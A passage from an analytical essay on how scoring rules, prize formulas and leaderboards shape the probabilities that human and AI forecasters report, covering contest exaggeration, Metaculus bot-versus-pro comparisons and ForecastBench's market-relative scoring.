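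Moving forecasts away from 50% also lowers every forecast below 50%, so it helps a model that simply overestimates how often questions resolve Yes. GPT-OSS-120B seems to have had this fault before Turtel and colleagues trained it, since training reduced its bias and gave it many more low forecasts. A model that hasn't learned that only 27% of such questions resolve Yes might be reporting its actual estimates, but shrinking them toward the wrong base rate.

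In another result from *AIA Forecaster*, however, the system failed to fall back on base rates when it lacked current evidence. On 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. A constant 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Without search, the system made confident forecasts that were often wrong. The final step that pushes forecasts away from 50% may have made this worse, and 64 markets is a small sample.

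In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same √3 multiplier to a more recent system, a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news. Its Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on 1,587 ForecastBench questions, while shrinking the forecasts slightly toward zero improved the score to 0.1498. Both changes are small, but if the forecaster had been hedging strongly toward 50%, the multiplier should have helped.

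Hedging can also vary by topic within a single system. The forecaster in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics. Any single multiplier would make the forecasts for one of these sources worse. The study therefore adds a separate constant for each source while keeping the same multiplier for all. The constants can correct forecasts that are generally too high or too low for one source, but making Polymarket forecasts less extreme and DBnomics forecasts more extreme would take separate multipliers.

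A correction fitted to one set of questions may also work less well on another. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to an older benchmark, it improved the ForecastBench score only to 0.1104, compared with 0.1071 when they fitted it to other ForecastBench questions.

Recalibration can help a lot when a model is badly miscalibrated. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. Training had already corrected most of the miscalibration that Platt scaling could fix. The best trained model still led afterward, with a Brier score of 0.171 compared with 0.200 for Claude Opus 5, because recalibration barely changed how well any model ranked the outcomes.

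Yuan and colleagues came closest to separating miscalibration from poor use of evidence. They trained a smaller model to revise the GPT-5.1 forecasts after reading the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions, which improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When the smaller model saw only the questions and probabilities, the improvement was 2.7%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, so random variation between runs was also a substantial part of the error. A forecaster with these faults needs more runs and better use of its evidence, which pushing its probabilities away from 50% doesn't provide.

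## Do rankings and prizes reward exaggerated forecasts?

Suppose eleven forecasters compete for a single prize, which goes to the best Brier score on one question. All eleven believe the event has an 80% chance, and ten of them report 80%. If the eleventh also reports 80%, its chance of winning the prize is one in eleven, or about 9%. If it reports 81%, it wins alone whenever the event happens, so its chance is 80%. Any other report above 80% gives it the same chance. Even reporting 79% gives it a 20% chance, because it wins alone if the event doesn't happen. Moving from 80% to 81% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0001 points.

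The ten rivals can reason the same way, which pushes the reports to the extremes. In one stable outcome, nine forecasters report 100% and two report 0%. Each of the nine wins with probability 0.8/9, or 8.9%, each of the two wins with probability 0.2/2, or 10%, and nobody can improve their chance by changing only their own report. No single report is close to the 80% that everyone believes, but the average of the eleven is 82%.

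### A bonus for beating one rival

In Lichtendahl and Winkler's 2007 model, two forecasters predict one event, and each forecaster's payoff is a weighted mix of a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. Each also has private information, so neither knows exactly what the other will report.

A simplified version shows how the two parts of the payoff trade off. Give the bonus a weight of w and the negative Brier score a weight of 1 − w. The forecaster believes 80%, and the rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere between 70% and 90%. Assume that this report contains no further information about the event. Raising one's own report by a percentage point then overtakes the rival in 5% of cases, and in those cases the chance of winning the bonus rises from 20% to 80%. The gain is proportional to the size of the move, while the cost in Brier score is proportional to its square, so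 some exaggeration always pays. For a belief p, the best report exceeds it by

w · f · (2p − 1) / (2(1 − w)),

where f measures how tightly the rival's possible reports cluster and equals 5 here. A bonus weight of 1% moves the best report from 80% to 81.5%, and a weight of 5% moves it to 87.9%. Someone who believes 50% has no reason to move, because both sides of the rival are equally likely to win.

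A forecaster has a stronger incentive to exaggerate when a rival is more confident. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other reports 90%. The first expects a 20% chance of winning with an honest report, but an 80% chance with any report above 90%.

### Misreporting in real contests

Landgraf's winning entry in the 2017 basketball contest is still the clearest documented case, because he said he optimized it for a top-five finish. Witkowski and colleagues add that this kind of strategy takes effort away from forecasting, since a contestant who models the competitors has less time to model the games.

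Sempere and Lawsen found a public comment by a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, a geopolitical forecasting platform. He was explaining his forecast on whether the U.S. government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook before January 2025. He wrote that a Yes would earn him many points, while the question could resolve No only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score. He deliberately misreported his forecast to gain points, but his motive was the delay rather than a prize for rank.

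Two admissions don't show how common the practice is, so Sempere and Lawsen simulated contests to see whether it would help forecasters win. In one contest, 35 forecasters answered 10 yes-or-no questions. Ten were skilled and reported honestly. Another five were equally skilled but moved their forecast on the question closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Over 10,000 runs, the five who exaggerated reached the top five most often, followed by lucky unskilled forecasters. The honest skilled forecasters reached it least often.

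Exaggeration helped less in a simulated contest with five questions about quantities, such as a price or a date. A perfect forecaster competing against 30 others finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest reports and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of them. Sempere and Lawsen also varied the number of questions and found that the gain from distorting a single answer was much smaller beyond about ten questions.

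Competition can also discourage people from sharing information. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus said they now comment less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes.

### When the leader hedges

A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive, to hedge, because a steadier score protects the lead. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved that this incentive can persist no matter how many questions a contest has. They were partly testing a common belief that honesty becomes the best strategy in the long run.

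Suppose every event has a 90% chance, one forecaster knows this, and all the others report 50% each time. The others get a Brier score of exactly 0.25 on every question. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 90%, its average beats 0.25 only if more than 70% of the events happen. If it reports 70% instead, more than 60% is enough. By hedging, it therefore wins whenever it would have won with honest reports, and in some other cases too, even though its expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13.

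With 12 events, hedging reduces the leader's chance of losing from 2.6% to 0.4%. With 100, an honest leader would almost never lose, so hedging would help little. A long contest can still identify the best forecaster under these conditions, but the winner might report 70% while believing 90%, which would mislead anyone who uses the winner's probabilities.

Monroe and colleagues also found conditions that keep two forecasters nearly honest. Each must have roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning and be unsure enough about the other's reports. The chance of winning then rises almost in a straight line with the score, so maximizing one nearly maximizes the other. They expect three or more good forecasters to exaggerate, because each has to beat the luckiest of the others. They suggest revealing less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that entrants don't know whether they are far ahead or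 behind.

### Metaculus's two prize formulas

Metaculus splits prize money among many forecasters, which weakens the incentive to gamble on first place. Until March 2024, it divided the money in proportion to each forecaster's "take". To calculate the take, it added up the forecaster's relative scores, took the exponential of the sum, and multiplied by coverage, the fraction of the time the forecaster had a prediction standing.

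The exponential cancels the logarithm in the log score. If the scores use natural logarithms, each question multiplies a forecaster's take by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, divided by the median forecaster's probability for that outcome. As the die example showed, a score equal to the probability given to the correct answer is improper. Suppose a forecaster with a small share of the pool believes an event is 80% likely, while the others' forecasts, weighted by their takes, average 70%. Reporting 80% raises the forecaster's expected share by about 5%, and reporting nearly 100% raises it by about 14%.

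In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains that this formula's exponential concentrated the prize money too much, while sharing it in direct proportion to total scores would have spread it too thinly to reward excellence. Since March 2024, Metaculus has instead made each prize proportional to the square of the sum of a forecaster's Peer scores, and anyone with a negative sum gets nothing. When Sylvain applied both formulas to past tournaments, the best forecaster's average share fell from 41% under the old formula to 21% under the new one, while the top ten's combined share rose from 61% to 73%. The comparison used existing forecasts, so it can't show how people would change their forecasts under the new formula.

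### How close is "essentially proper"?

The new formula is still nonlinear. For a total score T,

expected T² = (expected T)² + variance of T.

A forecaster can therefore increase the expected prize by making the total more variable, as long as the average doesn't fall too much.

With N independent questions, the first term grows with N² and the variance only with N. Say an honest forecaster gains μ points per question on average. Raising every report by a small amount x lowers that average by c · x², because the Peer score is proper, but raises the variance per question by v · x. The best exaggeration is then approximately

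x = v / (4 · c · μ · N).

For a forecaster with a clear edge, doubling the number of questions halves the optimal amount of exaggeration. The formula stops holding as the edge, μ, approaches zero, because a forecaster with no edge has no expected prize to lose by exaggerating.

The table gives the best report for someone who believes every event has an 80% chance. The calculation includes the rule that negative totals earn nothing, and treats the other forecasters' takes as fixed. In the middle column, the rivals all report 60%, so an honest forecaster gains about 9 Peer points per question. In the last column, the rivals also report 80%, so an honest forecaster gains none.

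| Independent questions | Best report if rivals say 60% | Best report if rivals say 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 90% |
| 100 | 82% | 87% |
| 200 | 81% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 80.2% | 82% |

"Essentially proper" is a fair description of the middle column with a few hundred questions. Even with 50 questions, the best exaggeration raises the expected prize by only about 6%. In the last column, the exaggeration shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Reporting less than 80% there would work almost as well as exaggerating, because the gain comes from differing from the rivals.

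Correlated questions weaken the guarantee for everyone. If the scores on every pair of questions have a correlation of 0.02, a total over 1,000 questions varies about as much, relative to its average, as a total over 48 independent ones. The strong forecaster's best report would then be about 84%, not 80.2%. If all the questions depended on one election, the best report would be 99.9%, the highest Metaculus accepts. Metaculus gives less weight to questions it considers highly correlated, which helps when its staff can recognize the connection in advance.

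A minimum prize gives forecasters another small reason to gamble. Tournaments that end after June 1, 2025 pay no prizes below $50, so a forecaster on track for $45 has little to lose by taking risks and may gain a payment.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning exactly follows a proper score. It works as follows for one question and n forecasters.

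1. Give each forecaster a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the binary Brier score.
2. Start everyone with a 1/n chance of winning.
3. Subtract the average score of the other forecasters from each forecaster's own score, divide the difference by n, and add the result to that forecaster's chance.
4. Draw the winner using these chances, which always add up to 1.

In this formula, a forecaster's report affects only that forecaster's score, so the report with the best expected score also gives the best chance of winning. In the opening example, an honest report gives the eleventh forecaster a 9.1% chance of winning, and claiming certainty reduces it to 8.7%. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores would also produce chances that add up to 1, but it would distort reports in the same way as the division in GRPO, because the sum depends on the outcome.

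Skill makes little difference in a single draw, since even a perfect forecaster whose rivals are all completely wrong has only a 2/n chance of winning. Averaging each forecaster's chances over many questions keeps honest forecasts optimal even when the questions are correlated, but the 2/n limit remains. Witkowski and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%.

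The second version is incentive-compatible only if the questions are independent and forecasters believe they are. Both versions need a bounded score, so they can't use the log score. They work whatever a forecaster's attitude to risk, because anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of getting it. But both assume that forecasters want only the prize, not the prestige of a high rank.

Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many questions such lotteries need. In the earlier example, an organizer wants a nearly best forecaster out of 100, and about 1,520 questions are enough if everyone reports honestly. For the lottery with a draw for each question, the formula that Witkowski and colleagues proved gives about 18 million questions, and Frongillo and colleagues' tighter analysis reduces this to about 440,000. They also propose a single draw in which a forecaster's chance of winning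 is proportional to the exponential of η times its total score, where η is a small number. Forecasters then do best by reporting within one percentage point of their beliefs, and about 166,000 questions are enough.

These are worst-case guarantees, and real contests could need far fewer questions. Still, the 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of only 2,278 yes-or-no questions. The exponential lottery scales better to large contests. By the same formulas, a contest with 1,000 forecasters needs about 212,000 questions with the exponential lottery and 5.6 million with the lottery that holds a draw for each question.

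This method and Metaculus's old formula both use an exponential, but only this method first shrinks the scores by a factor η. When η is tiny, one question barely changes a forecaster's chance of winning, and the exponential is almost a straight line over that range.

### Several entries from one developer

None of these contest models account for AI developers being able to run many versions of a forecaster at little extra cost. In the opening example, a developer with two entries could submit 79% and 81% against ten rivals at 80%, and one of the two would win whatever happened. Both reports are within a point of the truth, so their average scores would be almost indistinguishable from those of an honest forecast.

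The same trick works in a longer contest if many answers depend on one election. A developer could enter one system per candidate, each built to assume that its candidate will win, and advertise whichever system does well.

Entering several bots can also raise a competitor's best score without any exaggeration. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, in which eleven of Metaculus's own bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. Metaculus found that the differences between their scores could be due to noise. The top ten bots in the tournament averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. If eleven equally good bots had scores that noisy and their luck was independent, the highest score would be about 3.4 points above their true level on average, which is more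 than half of the gap between first and tenth place. Bots that share a model probably share some of their luck too, so the real effect would be smaller.

A lottery makes this problem worse. If 20 developers enter one system each, every entry starts with a 5% chance. A developer who adds ten copies controls 11 of 30 entries and has about a 37% chance of winning. An organizer could prevent this by allowing each developer only one prize entry, chosen before the questions open.

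Fake entrants can also distort a relative score. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who creates extra accounts to make bad forecasts on questions she has answered, which makes her real account look better by comparison. Everyone else who answered those questions also gains, so the tactic helps her most on questions that few rivals attempt.

### Short contests and the Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

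The Cup is a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which appeared before the September result, stressed how much luck affects the placings. An entry from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the spring Cup but was about 40th partway through the summer one. The spring bot tournament had 297 questions, and its confidence intervals were 8.5 points wide. With fifty questions, they would have been about 21 points wide, far wider than the gap between first and tenth place.

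The Cup is therefore weak evidence about which AI system is best, but somewhat better evidence about AI systems as a group. AI systems held five of the top ten places partway through the summer, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The article, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, nevertheless described such successes as more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head comparisons.

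Forecasters can also gain by exaggerating in a contest of this length. In the table above, the reports that maximized the expected cash prize at fifty questions were 84% and 90% for a belief of 80%. Human entrants in the summer Cup shared $5,000, but a company that sells forecasts may value a headline about winning far more than that. Headlines go mainly to the first few places, so the reputational reward favors gambling more than the official prize formula does.

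Some of these companies also bet on their forecasts, which penalizes overconfidence directly. FutureSearch, for example, had gained 6% since June on a portfolio of about $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi. But a developer can submit different probabilities to a contest than the ones it bets on.

Short contests with AI entrants will continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) announced a contest with about 35 questions and a $10,000 prize pool, and AI systems are eligible for the prizes.

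### Extremizing to improve an average

Forecasters sometimes move a probability toward 0% or 100% to correct an average that is too cautious, rather than to gain rank. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that raises it to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and forecast about 84%. If both forecasters had read the same article, 70% would be right. The best correction therefore depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

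The Good Judgment Project, which won a U.S. intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, used this method. Sempere and Lawsen quote an account in which a combined forecast of 70% might become 85%. They also question some of the evidence for extremizing, because the tournament's scoring rule was improper. It gave extra weight to the early days of questions that resolved early. In one of their examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening, and if it happens, it does so halfway through the question's life. Under the tournament's rule, an initial forecast of 75% gets the best expected score. Some of the apparent benefit of extremizing could therefore have come from the rule, although they think the effect was probably small.

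In a discussion of an earlier version of Sempere and Lawsen's paper, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds forecasting platforms, reported that simple extremizing improved the crowd's Brier score. It did so even when forecasters could see the crowd's forecast, which might be expected to make their evidence overlap more.

Contestants' exaggeration can partly replace the extremizing that a statistician would otherwise apply to the average forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, under one standard model of private and public information, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. An operator who assumes the forecasts are honest and extremizes their average could then push it too far.

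Adjusting forecasts to make them more accurate should improve their expected proper score on new questions, and a developer can use past outcomes to estimate how large the adjustment should be. Exaggerating forecasts to gain rank worsens the expected score. The best amount of exaggeration for that purpose depends on the number of rivals, what they are likely to report and the entrant's current position.

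### Have bots exaggerated for rank?

No published study has shown an AI forecaster, or its developer, exaggerating probabilities to gain rank. The closest evidence is a Metaculus survey of how developers built their bots for the spring 2026 tournament. Bots whose code extremized their predictions tended to have lower average scores, with a correlation of −0.30 across 41 bots. The correlation wasn't statistically significant, even before Metaculus corrected for having tested 33 features.

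Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that forecasts were exaggerated to gain rank. Such exaggeration should lower the average score, but so should a well-meant correction that is too strong. Overconfident forecasts alone wouldn't prove that a developer was gaming the ranking either, because training with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can produce them without any contest. A better test would compare a system's submitted forecasts with its forecasts when no ranking is at stake. Strategic exaggeration should appear only in the submissions, and it should grow when the system falls behind late in a contest.

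## Does scoring against a crowd or market change what pays?

A score can depend on other people's forecasts even when no prize depends on rank. Metaculus's Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each of the others'. It replaced a score that compared each forecaster with the median of the others' forecasts. The table gives both scores, on the Peer score's scale, for three forecasters who report 80%, 60% and 40% on the same question.

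| Report | Peer score if Yes | Peer score if No | Median-relative score if Yes | Median-relative score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +49.0 | −89.6 | +47.0 | −91.6 |
| 60% | +5.9 | +14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −54.9 | +75.2 | −56.0 | +69.3 |

The three Peer scores always add up to zero. The forecaster in the middle gains on either outcome, because one rival always misses badly and pulls down the rivals' average score. Someone who copied the median of the others' forecasts got exactly 0 under the older score, but can usually expect a gain under the Peer score. Metaculus reports that its Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, averages 14.8 Peer points and has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters over every two-year period since 2016.

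Both scores remain proper on a single question as long as the other forecasts are fixed, because the forecaster's own report can't change what the platform subtracts. If the forecaster who reports 80% also believes it, that report has an expected Peer score of 21.3, and reporting 90% instead lowers the expected score to 16.9. The 4.4-point loss is the same as under the log score alone.

### When rivals can react

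The guarantee weakens if publishing a forecast changes the forecasts it competes with. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, and a single rival starts at 60% but will move a quarter of the way toward whatever the forecaster publishes. The forecaster's best expected relative score comes from reporting about 77%. If the rival would move halfway, the best report is about 74.5%. Reporting below 80% makes the forecaster's own report less accurate in expectation, but it also keeps the rival further from 80%.

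On a large platform this hardly matters, since one report among hundreds barely moves the median that everyone sees. Sharing evidence can have a much larger effect. Suppose a forecaster finds an article that justifies moving from 60% to 80% while everyone else stays at 60%. The expected Peer score is 9.2 if the forecaster keeps quiet, but zero if the forecaster posts the article and everyone moves to 80%. A score against a fixed baseline doesn't have this problem, because the expected Baseline score is 28 whether or not the others read the article.

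The reluctance to share information that Sempere and Lawsen described in tournaments can therefore arise even without a prize. But forecasters have little reason to delay the forecast itself, because Metaculus averages scores over the life of a question and assigns a score of zero to the time before a forecaster's first forecast. A forecaster therefore scores best by forecasting early and not explaining why.

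### Professionals against bots

Metaculus largely avoids these problems when it compares AI systems with its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their record on the platform. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. They had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten bots for the bot team by their scores on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions couldn't affect the selection.

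Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to the actual outcome. If the bot team's median is 70% and the Pro team's is 75%, the bot team scores −6.9 on a Yes and +18.2 on a No.

The bots averaged −1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 the gap was smaller still, with the Pros ahead by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% probability on a typical question, these averages correspond to the bots giving it about 57% in 2025, 69.1% in spring 2026 and 69.8% in summer.

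The summer result was a statistical tie, but it doesn't show that the teams are equally good. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. Together with the 0.26-point lead, that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a true lead of six points for either side would still fit the data. The summer estimate is closer to zero than the spring one, but less precise.

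The average also doesn't show how often each team won or by how much. Metaculus found that the Pros were ahead on 64% of the spring questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The log score penalizes large misses heavily, so a rule that penalized them less might have shown a clearer gap between the teams.

The bots' score against the Pro team also depends on which bots are in the team. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The bot team therefore combines selected systems that do less well individually. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. The Metaculus Cup, which an AI system won that September, also ranks individual entrants rather than teams.

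A relative score cancels out the difficulty of a question, because both sides face it. It can't show whether both sides forecast well or both forecast badly, and its size depends on who else enters. If a fourth forecaster joins the three in the opening example and reports 5%, and the event happens, the Peer score for the 80% forecast rises from 49 to 125. When everyone answers every question, ranking by total Peer score gives the same order as ranking by total log score. The two orders can differ when entrants answer different sets of questions.

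Some bots also gained points without forecasting better. Certain numeric questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, could only have whole-number answers, but the platform accepted continuous distributions. Bots could submit a distribution with a tall spike at each whole number, which raised their log scores. People had to draw their distributions on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus converts such questions to a discrete format when it discovers the problem.

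### ForecastBench's market score

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, compares forecasters with a market price instead of with each other. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and the other half come from public datasets. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) worked out from the published code how the benchmark's tournament leaderboard scores the market questions.

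1. Take the squared error of the forecast and subtract the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due.
2. Average the results over the forecaster's questions.
3. Add back the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 on August 11, 2026.
4. Take the square root, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 100. The result is the Brier Index.

Until the last step, this is an ordinary proper score with a constant subtracted. If the true probability is p, the forecast is q and the price is m, the expected adjusted score is

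(p − q)² − (p − m)².

A perfectly informed forecaster has the largest possible expected advantage over the market, equal to the square of the market's error. If the price is 70% and the true probability is 80%, that advantage is only 0.01. In the benchmark's human comparison, the superforecasters' median forecast has an adjusted score of −0.0173, where lower is better. For an expected advantage that large to be possible, the price must have differed from the true probability by at least 13 percentage points on a typical question. However, the score is based on only 57 resolved market questions, and its confidence interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016.

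An earlier version of ForecastBench rewarded agreement with the crowd more directly. Until the real outcome of a market question was known, it scored forecasts against the crowd's forecast (ForecastBench slides, 2025), so a forecaster did best by predicting what the crowd would say. If a forecaster believed 80% and the crowd said 70%, reporting 80% brought a penalty of 0.01, while reporting 70% brought none.

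### Why the Brier Index isn't proper

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. On the Index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. They originally wrote that the Index was strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

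That was a mistake, because taking the square root of a Brier score can remove the incentive to report honestly. On a single question with no market adjustment, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects an Index of 58 from reporting honestly and 70 from reporting 100%. After two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute withdrew the claim in an addendum on March 5, 2026.

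The incentive to exaggerate for a higher Index shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance of resolving Yes, forecasting about 72% on each gives the best expected Index. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions, so the incentive is tiny if the questions are reasonably independent.

Converting scores to the Index doesn't change the order of the leaderboard. ForecastBench averages the scores before taking the square root, and a smaller number has a smaller square root, so the forecaster with the lowest average adjusted score has the highest Index. If the benchmark had taken the square root of each question's score before averaging, it would have ranked forecasters by their average distance from the outcome, and they could have scored better by claiming certainty.

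The new scale does affect comparisons of progress. On the day of the change, the projected date for AI to match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, even though no forecast had changed, because a straight line through Brier scores becomes a curve on the Index. A few months later, the institute announced that AI had probably caught up already.

### Copying the price

For each market question, entrants on the tournament leaderboard receive the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

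A forecaster with no information beyond what the market price reflects should believe the price, and a proper rule rewards reporting it, so copying the price doesn't exploit a flaw in the rule. Even a forecaster with some independent skill should stay close to the price. Suppose the price typically misses the true probability by 10 percentage points and a model's own estimate misses by 20, with unrelated errors. The best combination gives the price four times as much weight as the model's estimate, and it improves on the price's expected Brier score by only 0.002. A high correlation with prices therefore means that most of the model's score comes from the market, but it doesn't show whether the model copies blindly or makes its own estimate that adds little to the price.

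Dominus calculated that someone who submitted the displayed price on every question would have had a Brier Index of 70.93. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the displayed price had a Brier score of 0.0843, while the more recent price on the due date had a score of 0.0767. The superforecasters' index of 75.6 was less than five points above the copier's, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than the copier.

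The analysis also tested each of 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction meant to keep false positives to about 5% of the entrants flagged, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better. According to the stated method, the test used the market price from the due date, which was more accurate than the earlier price the entrants were shown and which nobody received. Dominus nevertheless describes the result as losing to the price shown. That displayed price would score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, so the figure of 442 probably overstates how many entrants did worse than copying what they saw. The count of leaderboard entries uses the displayed price but has no significance test.

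ForecastBench gives cleaner evidence of how much seeing the market price helps, because it runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher than both, so the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts worse on average.

### The parity dispute

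In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI was also the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The institute considered the ranking significant because market questions often call for judgment about unusual events.

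For Cassi's overall score, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so it found no significant difference between Cassi and the superforecasters. The institute added that its superforecasts dated from 2024 and that comparing them with newer systems required a statistical extrapolation. It said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that AI systems kept improving while the human forecasts they were compared with stayed fixed. The company, which sells superforecasters' services, said the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024 and had hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has matched superforecasters at their best, but it doesn't undermine the narrower claim that AI systems match the forecasts they actually made.

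The reply also cited Metaculus's Pros, who had led the bots by a large margin in the results then available. The spring comparison, which Wilson (2026) published that September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, was much closer.

Good Judgment's other main objection was that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently or merely processed market prices. It pointed to a Financial Times test on U.S. interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. The system's explanation for one forecast mentioned heavy reliance on market trackers. Good Judgment contrasted this with September 2025, when its superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score only 0.0064 worse, and a single success can't show that certainty was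 justified.

Dominus found that the superforecasters were also shown a market price on all 90 market questions in the human round, and some mentioned it when explaining their forecasts. Copying is therefore a reason to doubt that either the superforecasters' or the AI systems' scores reflect independent forecasting.

The August analysis tested whether Cassi or the superforecasters had beaten the market. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, and each was significantly better than zero when tested alone. Neither was significant after correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that the uncorrected results still deserve attention because other people had singled out these two entrants weeks earlier. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were recruited as a reference group before their questions resolved. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute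 had singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions.

Dominus also warns that a forecast close to the market price doesn't show whether the system used the displayed price, looked up a live one or reached the same number independently. Outside developers don't publish their prompts. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where two competent forecasters would often agree closely anyway.

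### Why the human score fell

The superforecasters' Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though they made their forecasts in July 2024 and never changed them. Their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, but ForecastBench adds the market's average Brier score over the whole pool back to it before taking the square root. That average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as new questions resolved, many of them hard for the market.

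Every entrant gets the same addition on a given day, which leaves the ranking unchanged but alters the percentage gaps between scores. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* used the April figures to calculate that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the August average and the same adjusted scores, it would have been about 33% larger than theirs. The adjusted scores are therefore better for following progress, because they don't change when the pool gets harder.

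### Limiting what entrants can copy

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions and has sometimes given forecasts from this period extra weight. It can also use a spot score, which counts only the forecast standing at one moment, usually when the Community Prediction appears, so a forecaster can't gain by copying the crowd afterward. The bot tournament keeps questions open for 90 minutes, hides forecasts and uses a spot score at closing time. Because entrants can't react to each other's forecasts, this design restores the condition under which a Peer score is proper on each question.

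Even if one platform's forecast is hidden, a system with web access might find a similar question on Polymarket, and a spot score would reward it for doing so. ForecastBench's Baseline leaderboard comes closer to measuring independent forecasting, because its models receive neither market prices nor search tools. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores on that board's market questions were improving by 0.036 a year, more than twice the rate on the tournament board. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

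Real users can normally see the market price, and a test without prices can't show a company whether paying for an AI forecast would improve on it. For this purpose, Dominus recommends marking a copier's score on the leaderboard and publishing the adjusted scores. Outside developers could also run their systems with and without the price, as ForecastBench does with its own models. The run without the price would measure independent skill, and the run with it would show whether the system improves on the price or makes it worse.

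## Can a forecaster gain by choosing its questions?

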